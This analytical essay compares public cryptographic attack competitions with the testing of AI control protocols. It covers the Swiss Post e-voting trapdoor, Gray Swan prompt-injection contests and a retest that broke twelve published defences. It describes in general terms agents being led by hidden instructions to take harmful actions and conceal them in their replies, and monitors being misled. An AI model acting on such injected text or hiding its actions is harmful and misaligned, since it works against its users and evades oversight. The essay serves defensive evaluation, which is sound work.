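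How much shorter an attack period could become depends on what the models are good at. If most attacks only require combining known results, a few weeks of intensive machine work might replace years of occasional human attention. Other attacks may depend on theory that nobody has developed. Models now help develop new theory too, but there is no good basis yet for predicting how long it will take them. Models also keep improving, so a design that survives attacks by this year's best model will need to be tested again with next year's.

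Designs that have only survived human attack now deserve less confidence than their age suggests. In Bernstein's invented example, at least ten of the 900 proposals that survive a competition are breakable, so a randomly chosen winner has at least a 1.1% risk of being breakable. Suppose AI systems could break another 50. The risk would then be 60 in 900, or 6.7%, and nobody could have learned this from the public record. If the AI systems attack during the competition, the organiser can remove those 50 before choosing, which leaves ten breakable schemes among 850 and lowers the risk to about 1.2%.

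The number 50 is made up, and the true figure surely differs between kinds of cryptography. Anthropic's search left AES's security margin intact, so its record now looks somewhat better. The search reduced HAWK's security margin, and the withheld discoveries concern systems that people have trusted for much longer than HAWK. If no capable model has seriously attacked a design, it seems wise to treat its survival before about 2026 as weak evidence of security, particularly if it relies on a single mathematical problem.

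### Who can still attack

Anyone can take part in a public attack period, but the best tools are no longer available to everyone. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public when it published the HAWK attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic found the withheld weaknesses with unreleased models. Both companies are now adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop customers from developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. An independent cryptanalyst may therefore have to use a weaker model, or one whose safeguards block some of the work. The GPT-5.6 attack on HAWK shows that people without access to Mythos could still find important flaws in the summer of 2026, but this may not last if the safeguards also cover competition candidates.

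The lack of a published attack is also weaker evidence of security than it used to be. Academic cryptanalysts want to publish their attacks, so when years passed without one, people could infer that the researchers who had looked had probably found nothing. AI companies don't need to publish, and three of the leading ones have reportedly stopped this research. If no attack on a candidate appears in 2027, the models may have failed to find one, nobody with a strong model may have been allowed to look, or somebody may have found an attack and told only the NSA. An organiser could distinguish these cases by getting AI companies to commit in advance to attacking every candidate and publishing both failures and successes, as CIRG suggests.

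The companies with the strongest attackers would often be testing their own control protocols. Anthropic had no stake in HAWK and gained prestige by breaking it, whereas an AI developer that breaks its own control protocol delays its product and gets bad publicity. Outsiders have a better incentive to find flaws, but they may have to attack the protocol with a weaker model than the one it is supposed to contain.

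## The Swiss Post voting system: public attack on a whole system

A control protocol is more like a voting system than a cipher, which is a single algorithm that its designers can publish in full. A voting system depends on software, servers, offices and people all working correctly, and an attacker can choose the weakest. In early 2019 Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, invited anyone to attack its new internet voting system. Nobody broke in, but three researchers who had not joined the test read the source code and found that an insider could have changed votes without the system's own checks detecting it.

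### The 2019 intrusion test

Swiss cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004, usually with a limited share of their voters. To offer it more widely, a canton needs a system with complete verifiability, which means that it produces mathematical evidence that auditors can use to tell whether anyone has manipulated the votes. Federal rules also require the provider to publish the source code. In April 2017 the federal government and the cantons added a public intrusion test, in which anyone may attack a running copy of the system.

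On 7 February 2019, Swiss Post published its code, for which its technology partner Scytl was responsible. The test ran from 25 February to 24 March. Swiss Post set aside 150,000 francs for rewards of 100 to 50,000 francs each. The largest rewards, starting at 30,000 francs, were for changing votes without voters or auditors noticing, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*. SCRT, a security company working for the government and the cantons, evaluated the reports.

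Testers could attack only Swiss Post's own voting infrastructure. The rules prohibited attacks on the cantons, the printing companies and Swiss Post's other services, as well as attempts to overload the servers. Swiss Post paid nothing for attacks on voters' own computers, or for tricking people with fake messages into departing from the planned procedures. The Federal Chancellery, the government office responsible for the trials, explains in *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* that overload attacks would disrupt the test and teach little, and that a test cannot realistically simulate human mistakes. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they removed from the test nearly all the people, and every organisation except Swiss Post, that the system depends on.

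According to the Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), 3,186 people from 137 countries registered, and 80 of them submitted 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16, all departures from best practice, and Swiss Post paid out 2,000 francs in total. No tester got into the infrastructure, changed a vote or found out how somebody had voted.

Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) overstates the effort when it says that "around 3,200 international IT experts" made targeted attacks on the system. Only 1,090 people or teams logged in to the test platform, and the Chancellery thought some participants were probably interested citizens rather than experts.

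### The flaw in the shuffle proof

Before an internet voting system decrypts the votes, it has to separate them from the voters' names. In Swiss Post's system, several servers did this in turn. Each one shuffled the encrypted votes and re-encrypted them, so that nobody could match the votes coming out with those going in. A dishonest server could have replaced some votes with its own during this step. Each server therefore had to produce a shuffle proof, which showed mathematically that it had passed on exactly the votes it received but did not reveal their new order.

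The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server commits to certain numbers before it learns which questions it will have to answer about them, and must not be able to change them afterwards. In a simplified version, a server that wants to commit to a number a picks a random number r and publishes

C = H^r × G^a,

where G and H are public values. As long as nobody knows how G and H are related, the server cannot later pretend that it committed to a different number. Suppose, however, that it knows that G = H^5. If it committed to a = 3 with r = 10, then C = H^10 × H^15 = H^25. It can now claim that it committed to a = 1 with r = 20, because H^20 × H^5 is also H^25.

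Each of Swiss Post's servers generated these public values itself, using a method that also produced the secret relation. Only deleting that secret prevented a dishonest operator from using it, and auditors could not check whether it had been deleted. Dual EC had a similar problem, because whoever chose its two public points could know a hidden relation between them.

*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) describes two ways to use this trapdoor. The first server could replace votes if it also knew the random numbers that voters' computers had used to encrypt them, for example because an attacker had infected those computers. The last server could replace votes without knowing these numbers, but only under certain election settings. The researchers attached forged proofs that passed the official verification. They saw no evidence either way on whether somebody had planted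 the trapdoor, and thought an honest misunderstanding of difficult cryptography would explain it.

Swiss Post responded in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. This is a weak defence, because shuffle proofs exist to protect an election against the people who run the servers. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

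Scytl also had a formal security proof for the system, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound. The proof could therefore be correct and still not rule out this flaw.

The researchers reported two further serious flaws that month. One affected the proof that the servers had decrypted the votes correctly, and the other affected the codes that voters receive by post and compare with those on their screens. A malicious program on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still display the right codes, so the voter would believe the vote had counted. Since 2016, four cantons had been using an older Swiss Post system with the same flaw. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation, saying that invalid votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box.

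### Outside the rules

Lewis, Pereira and Teague worked outside the test's rules. They never enrolled, and they downloaded an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine. So they gave up the legal immunity that Swiss Post promised to participants who followed its code of conduct.

They had a good reason to stay out. Official access to the code required signing a non-disclosure agreement. *How not to prove your election outcome*, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, quotes the agreement, which prohibited publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after the last communication with the owners about it. Someone who reported a flaw on the day the code came out would have had to keep quiet until 24 March, the last day of the test, and each further message would have restarted the 45 days. Lewis (2019), in *How Not To Secure An Election*, recalls that the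 team decided not to sign and to contact Swiss Post "as a courtesy". The team then agreed with Swiss Post and the Chancellery on when to go public, and did so on 12 March.

Swiss law arguably supported them. The federal ordinance on electronic voting entitles anyone to examine and run the published code and to publish studies of it. Critics complained that Swiss Post's terms restricted this right, and the Chancellery asked Swiss Post to revise the terms. Haines and colleagues credit the ordinance with making the discoveries possible.

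The Federal Chancellery responded to the findings the same day in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw in Swiss* (2019). It called the flaw significant, concluded that the system did not meet the legal requirements, and promised to review its own certification procedure. Swiss Post withdrew the older system from the national vote on 19 May and later abandoned it. It awarded the three researchers 5,000 francs, two and a half times the total paid to all participants in the test.

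In its final report, the Chancellery treats the three flaws as outside the test because nobody had found them by attacking the running system. But it calls them the most useful reports, and suggests that publicity about the test probably brought more people to the code, which seems plausible. Thomas Haines, a cryptographer based in Norway, and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences found the shuffle trapdoor independently, so specialists with access to the code apparently did not need years to see it.

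### The programme since 2021

Swiss Post published the core of a redesigned system in 2021 and started a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under published rules. Researchers can download the code, the specification and the cryptographic protocol from a public site, and run a complete election on their own computers. Swiss Post pays for flaws in any of these, without requiring an attack on a live server. The top reward is €230,000, for manipulating votes without voters or auditors detecting it. The company publishes the findings it accepts and treats research within the rules as legally authorised.

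The new design also had serious flaws. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) lists a high-severity flaw, found by Haines, Teague and Pereira, that let an attacker posing as honest parts of the system change the key that encrypts the votes. Swiss Post fixed it before any canton used the system.

*Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026), an article by a Swiss Post spokesman, reports that the programme had paid out about €246,000 by July 2026. Only 5,000 francs of this came from the intrusion tests of 2024 and 2025, so people reading the code and documents have probably earned most of the money. Sorting their reports takes a lot of work. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) lists 103 reports in three months, of which the company accepted five, rejected 84 and was still reviewing 14.

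Besides relying on volunteers, the Federal Chancellery hired outside experts, including Haenni and two colleagues, to review the older system after the 2019 flaws. It now commissions examinations of new releases. In March 2026 Orange Cyberdefense, as SCRT is now called, spent 15 working days attacking the application with access to its source code. It assigned no risk to attackers who had at most a voting card, and the lowest of four risk levels to attackers who had reached the software that manages election data.

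Swiss Post has repeated the public intrusion test every year since 2022. It confirmed one minor finding in each of the 2022, 2024 and 2025 tests. The 2026 test ran from 6 to 24 July. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, reports 85 submissions and six confirmed findings, for which Swiss Post paid about 38,000 francs. One high-severity finding could have made the voting server unavailable, but did not threaten the votes already cast. Of the other five, one was of medium severity and four were of low severity.

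Swiss Post had changed the test by switching off the outermost network protections for 20 selected testers, so that they could examine what lay behind them. Participation also rose, with 5,479 internet addresses connecting, compared with 2,600 the year before. The six findings therefore don't show that the system had become less secure. Dauner doesn't say how many of them came from the 20 testers, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more. If most came from those testers, the earlier tests had largely been measuring the outer protections.

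### The uncounted votes in Basel

On 8 March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. The votes had reached the electronic ballot box, but none of the keys for opening it worked, Swissinfo (2026) reports. According to an official statement quoted in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), the problem lay in a portable storage device that belonged to the canton and held a key needed for decryption, and the voting system itself was unaffected. Prosecutors later found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud, and the canton suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year.

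Swiss Post's bounty offers €30,000 to €40,000 to anyone who can put an undecryptable vote in the ballot box. Basel ended up with more than two thousand such votes because of a problem with equipment that the bounty does not cover and that the 2019 rules had put off limits. A hacker who obeyed the rules could not have tested for this problem, whether it was caused by accident or sabotage.

The public test excluded the cantons, but the Chancellery had hired Orange Cyberdefense to assess whether Basel-Stadt and three other cantons met the federal requirements. Checking whether a canton meets requirements is different, however, from trying to make its procedures fail.

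### Live attacks and design review

A live test can find faults that exist only in the installed system, such as a badly configured server or a protection that somebody forgot to switch on. The company Objectif Sécurité (2023) examined the server software on a local copy and notes that such a copy lacks many of the real environment's security controls. Someone who reads only the design has to assume that the operators built and installed the system correctly, and that assumption may no longer hold when the operation changes. Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026) reports that Swiss Post plans to hand part of the operation to the telecommunications company Swisscom from 2028.

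The shuffle trapdoor was a different kind of fault, because a server that has it behaves exactly like a sound one until somebody exploits it, and even then the forged proof passes verification. Thousands more testers with sample voting cards would have been no more likely to notice it. People reading the code, however, could consider what a dishonest server would be able to do without first breaking into one.

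The scope rules determine how much a clean result covers. In the 2019 test, outsiders who were not allowed to deceive anyone or touch the cantons' equipment tried for four weeks to break into Swiss Post's servers and failed. The result is useful, and the Chancellery had stated that the test could not prove the system unhackable. But Swiss Post's headline, "Ballot box not hacked", suggests something much broader, and it appeared in the same announcement that withdrew the system from the next vote.

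An organiser could easily make the same mistake with a control protocol. The protocol has to stop the AI model, which is already inside the system, much as the dishonest server was. Participants who try to break in from outside would be testing a different defence. They need to start with the access and knowledge the model would have, and to earn rewards for flaws they find by analysing the protocol, even if they don't carry out an attack. The rules should also let them try to mislead the human reviewers, since a protocol that depends on human review can fail if the reviewers are misled, even when all its software works.

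## Public prize competitions against AI agents

In September 2024 Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, held its first public contest, in which 631 people made about 100,000 attempts to get harmful output from 25 AI models. It then turned the contest into a permanent website, the Gray Swan Arena. Gray Swan (2024) argued that professional red teams are useful but cannot predict what will happen when a model goes public. By early December 2026 the company had run 19 challenges against 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

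The larger contests target agents, which can send emails, spend money or change files on somebody's behalf. An agent's operator gives it rules, and participants try to make the agent break those rules. They can chat with the agent directly or hide instructions in material it reads, so that it acts against its user or operator. The second method is called prompt injection, though researchers often call it indirect prompt injection to distinguish it from attacks typed into the chat. Organisers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal.

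*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) analyses a public prize competition from the spring of 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a smaller one devoted to hidden instructions.

| | Agent competition | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks, results published in March 2026 |
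| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 37 count in the results |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | About 62,000 (3.5%) | 8,648 (3.2%) |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

### The 2025 agent competition

The main sponsor was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed prize money. The 22 models came from eight companies, and several were not yet on the market. Each scenario gave the agent a job, simulated tools and rules, and gave participants a goal. In one, the agent was a medical clerk, and participants had to obtain another patient's records from it. New scenarios appeared every week.

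The rules of Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* rewarded breadth. Half of the prize money went to the participants who broke the most combinations of model and scenario, with no extra points for breaking the same combination again. A further $10,000 went to those who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. This was sensible, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly secure. Participants had to write their attacks without automated tools and keep them private until 30 days after the event.

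An AI judge ruled on each submission immediately. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to human experts from the UK institute, which also helped to calibrate the AI judge.

Participants repeatedly broke every model in every scenario. Gray Swan (2025) published the rates by model, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet the hardest to break and Meta's Llama 3.3 the easiest. Seven of the 22 models appear there only under code names because their developers asked to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot use the results to choose among them. These seven had rates between 3.0% and 4.6%, neither the best nor the worst.

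The five leading participants tied at 924 breaks each, and the organisers ranked them by speed. With 44 scenarios and 21 models, there were 924 possible combinations, so all five had probably broken every model in every scenario within a month. A harder test might have separated both the participants and the models more clearly.

Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7%, much higher than the one in the table, because they count user sessions instead of single chats. By that measure, hidden instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct chat attacks 5.7%. Someone comparing the 12.7% with another competition's 3% could easily conclude that agents had become four times safer when only the counting method had changed.

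The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. One attack was enough to make the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. These attacks had all worked before, so the figures don't measure how well a beginner would do. But an attacker who already has a collection of old attacks evidently has a large advantage, even against a new model.

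### The 2026 indirect prompt injection competition

Anthropic proposed the second competition, and the UK institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Participants controlled a piece of text that the agent would come across during its work, for example in an email or a code file. In eighteen scenarios the agent had specialised tools, in fifteen it did programming work, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen.

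An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply did not reveal this. Dziemian and colleagues added the second condition because users tend to read only the final reply. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and an AI model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on their experience with earlier contests and did not test other values on this data.

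The concealment condition greatly lowered the attack success rates. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest model to break, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also met the condition in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to break, took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts, and its reply met the condition in about a quarter of those.

The better definition depends on who is watching the agent and how quickly they can act. If a human reads each reply and can still reverse the action, attacks that the reply reveals do less damage. But if the agent has already sent confidential files to a stranger, the user learns about it too late. A competition for control protocols would have to choose a definition in advance, because the same protocol may look good under one and mediocre under the other.

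Participants could see the earlier conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try a different text after seeing how the agent responded. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, considers this the main advantage of such contests over fixed tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to their targets, while models become more robust to the known attacks in a fixed test.

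### What a success rate of 0.5% means

Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, warns that even a rate of 0.5% can matter, because a deployed agent may read thousands of pieces of outside material a day. The warning is fair, but it would be wrong to multiply the two numbers, because the rate applies to texts that somebody wrote as attacks with a full view of the conversation. Hardly any of the emails an agent reads are such attacks.

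The rate could also understate the danger from a skilled attacker because it averages over everyone's attempts, including beginners' attempts and experts' early experiments. An attacker may also get many tries. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 139 tries.

The chances were clearly not independent, however. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 320 per scenario if participants spread them evenly. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke it in only 13. So attacks worked fairly often in some scenarios and never worked in many others. A company that wants to deploy an agent would need to know which kind of scenario its use resembles, and it can't learn that from the average.

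Dziemian also reports that the number of successful attacks on each model kept growing at a roughly constant rate, with "no sign of a plateau", and infers that more effort always produced more breaks. This holds for the raw count, but the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so participants could change a few words of a successful attack and use it again. The paper suggests that several sudden increases came from participants reapplying a newly discovered strategy. Cryptanalysts would not count reuse of an attack as a second break. Testing whether a model was running out of weaknesses would require counting the substantially different attacks found each week.

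A successful attack on an agent also may not work twice. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of 2,679 successful attacks, many failed against the same model they had broken before. By contrast, the program that recovers SIKE keys works reliably for anyone who runs it. Organisers who test agents therefore need many attempts to get precise results, and Dziemian and colleagues admit that running each attack only once may have made their results less reliable.

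### Who gets the attack data

Gray Swan divided the data from the 2026 competition among three groups. The public received the scenarios, the judging software and 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, an open model whose weights anyone can download. The organisers chose these 95 because they had failed against every closed model. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open models. Only the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all the data.

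Publishing the rest would have given working attacks to anyone who wanted to use them against products in daily use. Gray Swan also wants to keep part of the data from the companies so that they cannot train their models to pass the test. In 2025, by contrast, it gave the companies that sponsored the competition the full set of attacks.

Microsoft, by contrast, published the dataset from LLMail-Inject, a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025 (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Researchers could develop prompt injections against specific defences on a platform that Microsoft provided, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), from the company's security response centre (MSRC). Full publication was presumably easier because Microsoft ran its own test platform and did not need the consent of a dozen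 competitors.

Partial release makes the results much harder to check. In the AES competition, anyone who doubted an attack could read the paper and work through it. An outside researcher can rerun Gray Swan's scenarios with new attacks, but cannot check from the published data whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was really 17 times easier to break than Opus 4.5. The 95 public attacks are of little help, since the organisers picked them for being harmless to the closed models. The two government institutes could check the comparison, and an independent analysis by either of them would add a good deal of credibility. (Researchers from both are among the paper's authors, so they are not complete outsiders.)

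### The relaunch of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched a redesigned Arena along with another contest on hidden instructions. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios each week until 2 November.

The public Arena offers only models with their guardrails in place, according to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. The company also runs private arenas for AI developers, in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements and sometimes test unguarded models. These restrictions probably reduce the risk of misuse, but they also mean the public knows less about the tests of unguarded models.

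Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In 2024, clever participants could usually get past the safeguards of even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the Arena's top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Setting up a test and an attack for today's agents takes much more technical knowledge. Gray Swan told participants in its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a six-week contest involving coding agents, that traditional hacking skills would matter as much as AI capabilities.

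About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community. The number hasn't fallen, but Fredrikson believes it would have if the company hadn't worked to keep people interested. The new site therefore includes training and beginners' challenges. He thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

A smaller pool of attackers makes a future fall in success rates harder to interpret, because rates would fall whether agents became more robust or the best attackers lost interest. Cipher competitions have the same problem when nobody publishes an attack on a candidate. Organisers could partly solve it by including an old model in every contest. If participants still broke the old model as often as before, they would have kept their skills, and a lower rate for the new models would probably reflect real progress.

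Models still differ widely in how easily attackers can break them. In a contest that Gray Swan held from 16 to 27 November 2026, attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break of the 24 models, succeeded in 0.3% of attempts. Attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest to break, succeeded in 11.4%.

### Many participants, few strong attackers

The competitions attracted far more people than cryptographers could hope to attract. In 2025, the average combination of model and scenario received almost 1,900 attempts. But in the 2026 competition, the 50 most active of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of the successful ones.

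Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked widely with only minor changes. They found five groups of nearly identical attacks, the largest of which covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. Four different people each wrote all the attacks in one of the four largest groups.

Hiring those four people might be cheaper, but it would be hard to identify them beforehand. Few companies looking for security experts would have approached a lawyer in Melbourne. Much of an open contest's value may lie in finding such people. Once an organiser has found them, it could learn more from a long engagement with a few of them than from another thousand beginners. Gray Swan seems to have reached a similar view, since it invites top performers to join its paid testing work.

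### What the comparisons between models show

Because everyone attacks the same scenarios, the competitions allow comparisons that a company's own red team cannot provide. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In the 2026 data, the correlation between a model's score on a difficult science exam and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar exam scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The developer seemed to matter more, with the Claude and GPT models resisting attacks better than most others.

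Uneven attention does not seem to explain the ranking. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant so that famous models would not attract all the attacks. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not fail more often. Bernstein had no such figures for NIST's post-quantum candidates.

Attacks also transferred mainly in one direction. The 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The sample is small, and participants may have reused ideas across models, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, an organiser with a limited budget should probably direct its best attackers at the strongest model, because attacks that work on it are likely to work on the others too.

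In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. A text that misleads a model may therefore also mislead a closely related model that monitors it, though neither competition tested this.

### How these contests differ from cipher competitions

Cipher competitions run for years, whereas contests against agents last a few weeks, partly because the models they target are soon replaced. The models tested in Dziemian and colleagues' March 2026 paper included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By November, the newest reports in Gray Swan's tracker were about GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

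Retesting with old attacks only partly measures a new model's robustness. Of the selected attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part in the competition, compared with 45% against its predecessor. Some of that gap arises because 344 of the 2,679 attacks came from people who had already broken the older model. Without those attacks, the older model's rate would still be 37% or more, so the new model was much better at resisting known attacks. But nobody had yet had the chance to adapt an attack to the new model, so Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter.

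The contests also cannot produce a break in the cryptographic sense, because the developers make no precise claim for an attacker to refute. They do not have to state in advance how often an agent will obey hidden instructions. If every model fails sometimes, one more failure does not eliminate any of them, so the organisers can only rank the models by how often they fail. The organisers do not select a standard, and the worst model in the ranking stays on sale.

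Participants know less about their target than a cryptanalyst does. They cannot inspect the model, and under the 2025 rules they risked disqualification for trying to work out which one they were attacking. This secrecy keeps the comparison between models fair, but it departs from Kerckhoffs's assumption that the enemy knows the system. The rules also banned automated tools, so the contest measured what people could do by hand. That was reasonable in 2025, but the results provide little evidence about an attacker who uses a strong AI model to search for weaknesses.

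Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring to AI companies, including some that sponsor its contests and enter their models. This gives it a commercial reason to show that agents are vulnerable, and another to avoid embarrassing its customers. There is no sign that either has distorted the figures, and the government institutes' involvement provides some protection. By contrast, NIST was not selling a cipher when it chose AES, and it could not let a candidate's designers compete anonymously.

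The most important difference for control protocols is that the participants attacked models without protective filters. Many companies use filters to check a model's inputs and outputs, much as a monitor does in a control protocol. Dziemian and colleagues left these filters out of their study and asked companies that normally use them to switch them off. A product with good filters might therefore do much better than the 2026 results suggest. Another human competition has tested published defences. The attackers were also outsiders trying to mislead an agent that was otherwise doing its job, and an agent that resists every hidden instruction could still try to cause harm itself.

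## Published AI defences retested by outsiders

The competition was part of a larger retest of 12 defences for language models, published in October 2025 by 14 researchers, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reported rates above 90% against most of them.

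Some of the defences protect agents against prompt injection. Others are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

### How the retest differed from the original tests

The designers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models. Some had run standard attack programs, but with little computing power and without adjusting them to the defence. The retesters used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence using knowledge of how it works.

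To attack agents, the retesters wrote a search program that proposed an attack, observed the response and tried again, up to 800 times per scenario. For several other defences, they trained an attacking model, which had 32 sessions of five attempts at each test case. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked at all, not how hard it was to break.

The table gives their results for seven defences on agents that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack comes with AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks. The median number of attempts covers only successful searches.

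| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median attempts | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

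The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, but the retesters reached 96%. They reached 98% against RPO and 100% against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and they got past Data Sentinel every time.

Of the 12 defences, the four filters (PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard) are the most similar to the monitor in a control protocol. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but agents that used it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Three of the four filters are small classifiers, and a strong model used as a monitor might do better.

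The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a designer who tested only with that attack could have reported a perfect score for a defence that did nothing. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence. Spotlighting lowered that rate to 47%. The retesters believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't try it.

Not all the retesters were outsiders. Chawin Sitawarin had helped design StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written about Prompt Sandwiching a year earlier. The retesters also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because attacks on these were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That technical reason is sensible, but it meant the sample excluded some of the defences most likely to survive. Five of the retesters had helped write CaMeL, so somebody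 else needs to test it.

### The human competition

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges and covered ten models and five defences. Each challenge paired a user's task with a harmful action that participants had to make the agent take. They submitted one text at a time, watched what the agent did and tried again. A program evaluated each result, and human judges decided appeals.

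A successful text earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens. The organisers paid $200 for the shortest successful text on each challenge. The seven highest scorers received between $250 and $8,000.

Participants beat every challenge. The organisers had hidden the models' names and had not told participants that some agents might have a defence, so participants could only react to what they saw.

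Each defended agent had an undefended twin with the same task, so comparing the two can show whether the defence helped. The paper lists 30 such pairs. The share of submissions that succeeded was higher with the defence in 17 pairs, lower in ten and the same in three. Participants may have reused texts that had already worked on the undefended twin, so the higher rates probably don't mean that the defences made the agents weaker. MELON accounts for five of the ten improvements, and on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4%.

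The human participants and the search program attacked 29 scenarios in common. Together, the participants broke all 29, while the program broke 69%. The best individual broke 75%, and the other two people who attempted every scenario did worse than the program. The combined result favours the humans because hundreds of people had separate tries and the program had one.

### The earlier retests of image defences

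Defences against manipulated images had also failed retests years before. Small changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it, and researchers proposed many ways to prevent this. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting such pictures, and retests in 2018 and 2020 broke further defences, often with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini, think language-model defences are tested less well now than image defences were a decade ago. Their 2025 retest followed one by Zhan and colleagues the same year, which bypassed eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

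Testing has improved somewhat since, though designers still test their own defences. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests its defence against an attacker trained to defeat it. *MINE* (2026) reports that an attacker with full knowledge of the defence had success rates of 4.76% on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. *RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its designers also tried an adaptive attack program, which mostly found nothing it could refine, but they did not count this failure as evidence that their defence works.

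### Why the designers' tests missed so much

Designers have a reason not to search too hard for attacks on their own defences, since a defence that its inventors have broken is difficult to publish. The retesters, by contrast, had a paper only if their attacks worked. Sitawarin and Schulhoff each later helped to break a defence they had developed or described, which fits this explanation, although by then they also had better tools and more help. A public attack period largely solves this incentive problem because attackers gain from breaking the defence.

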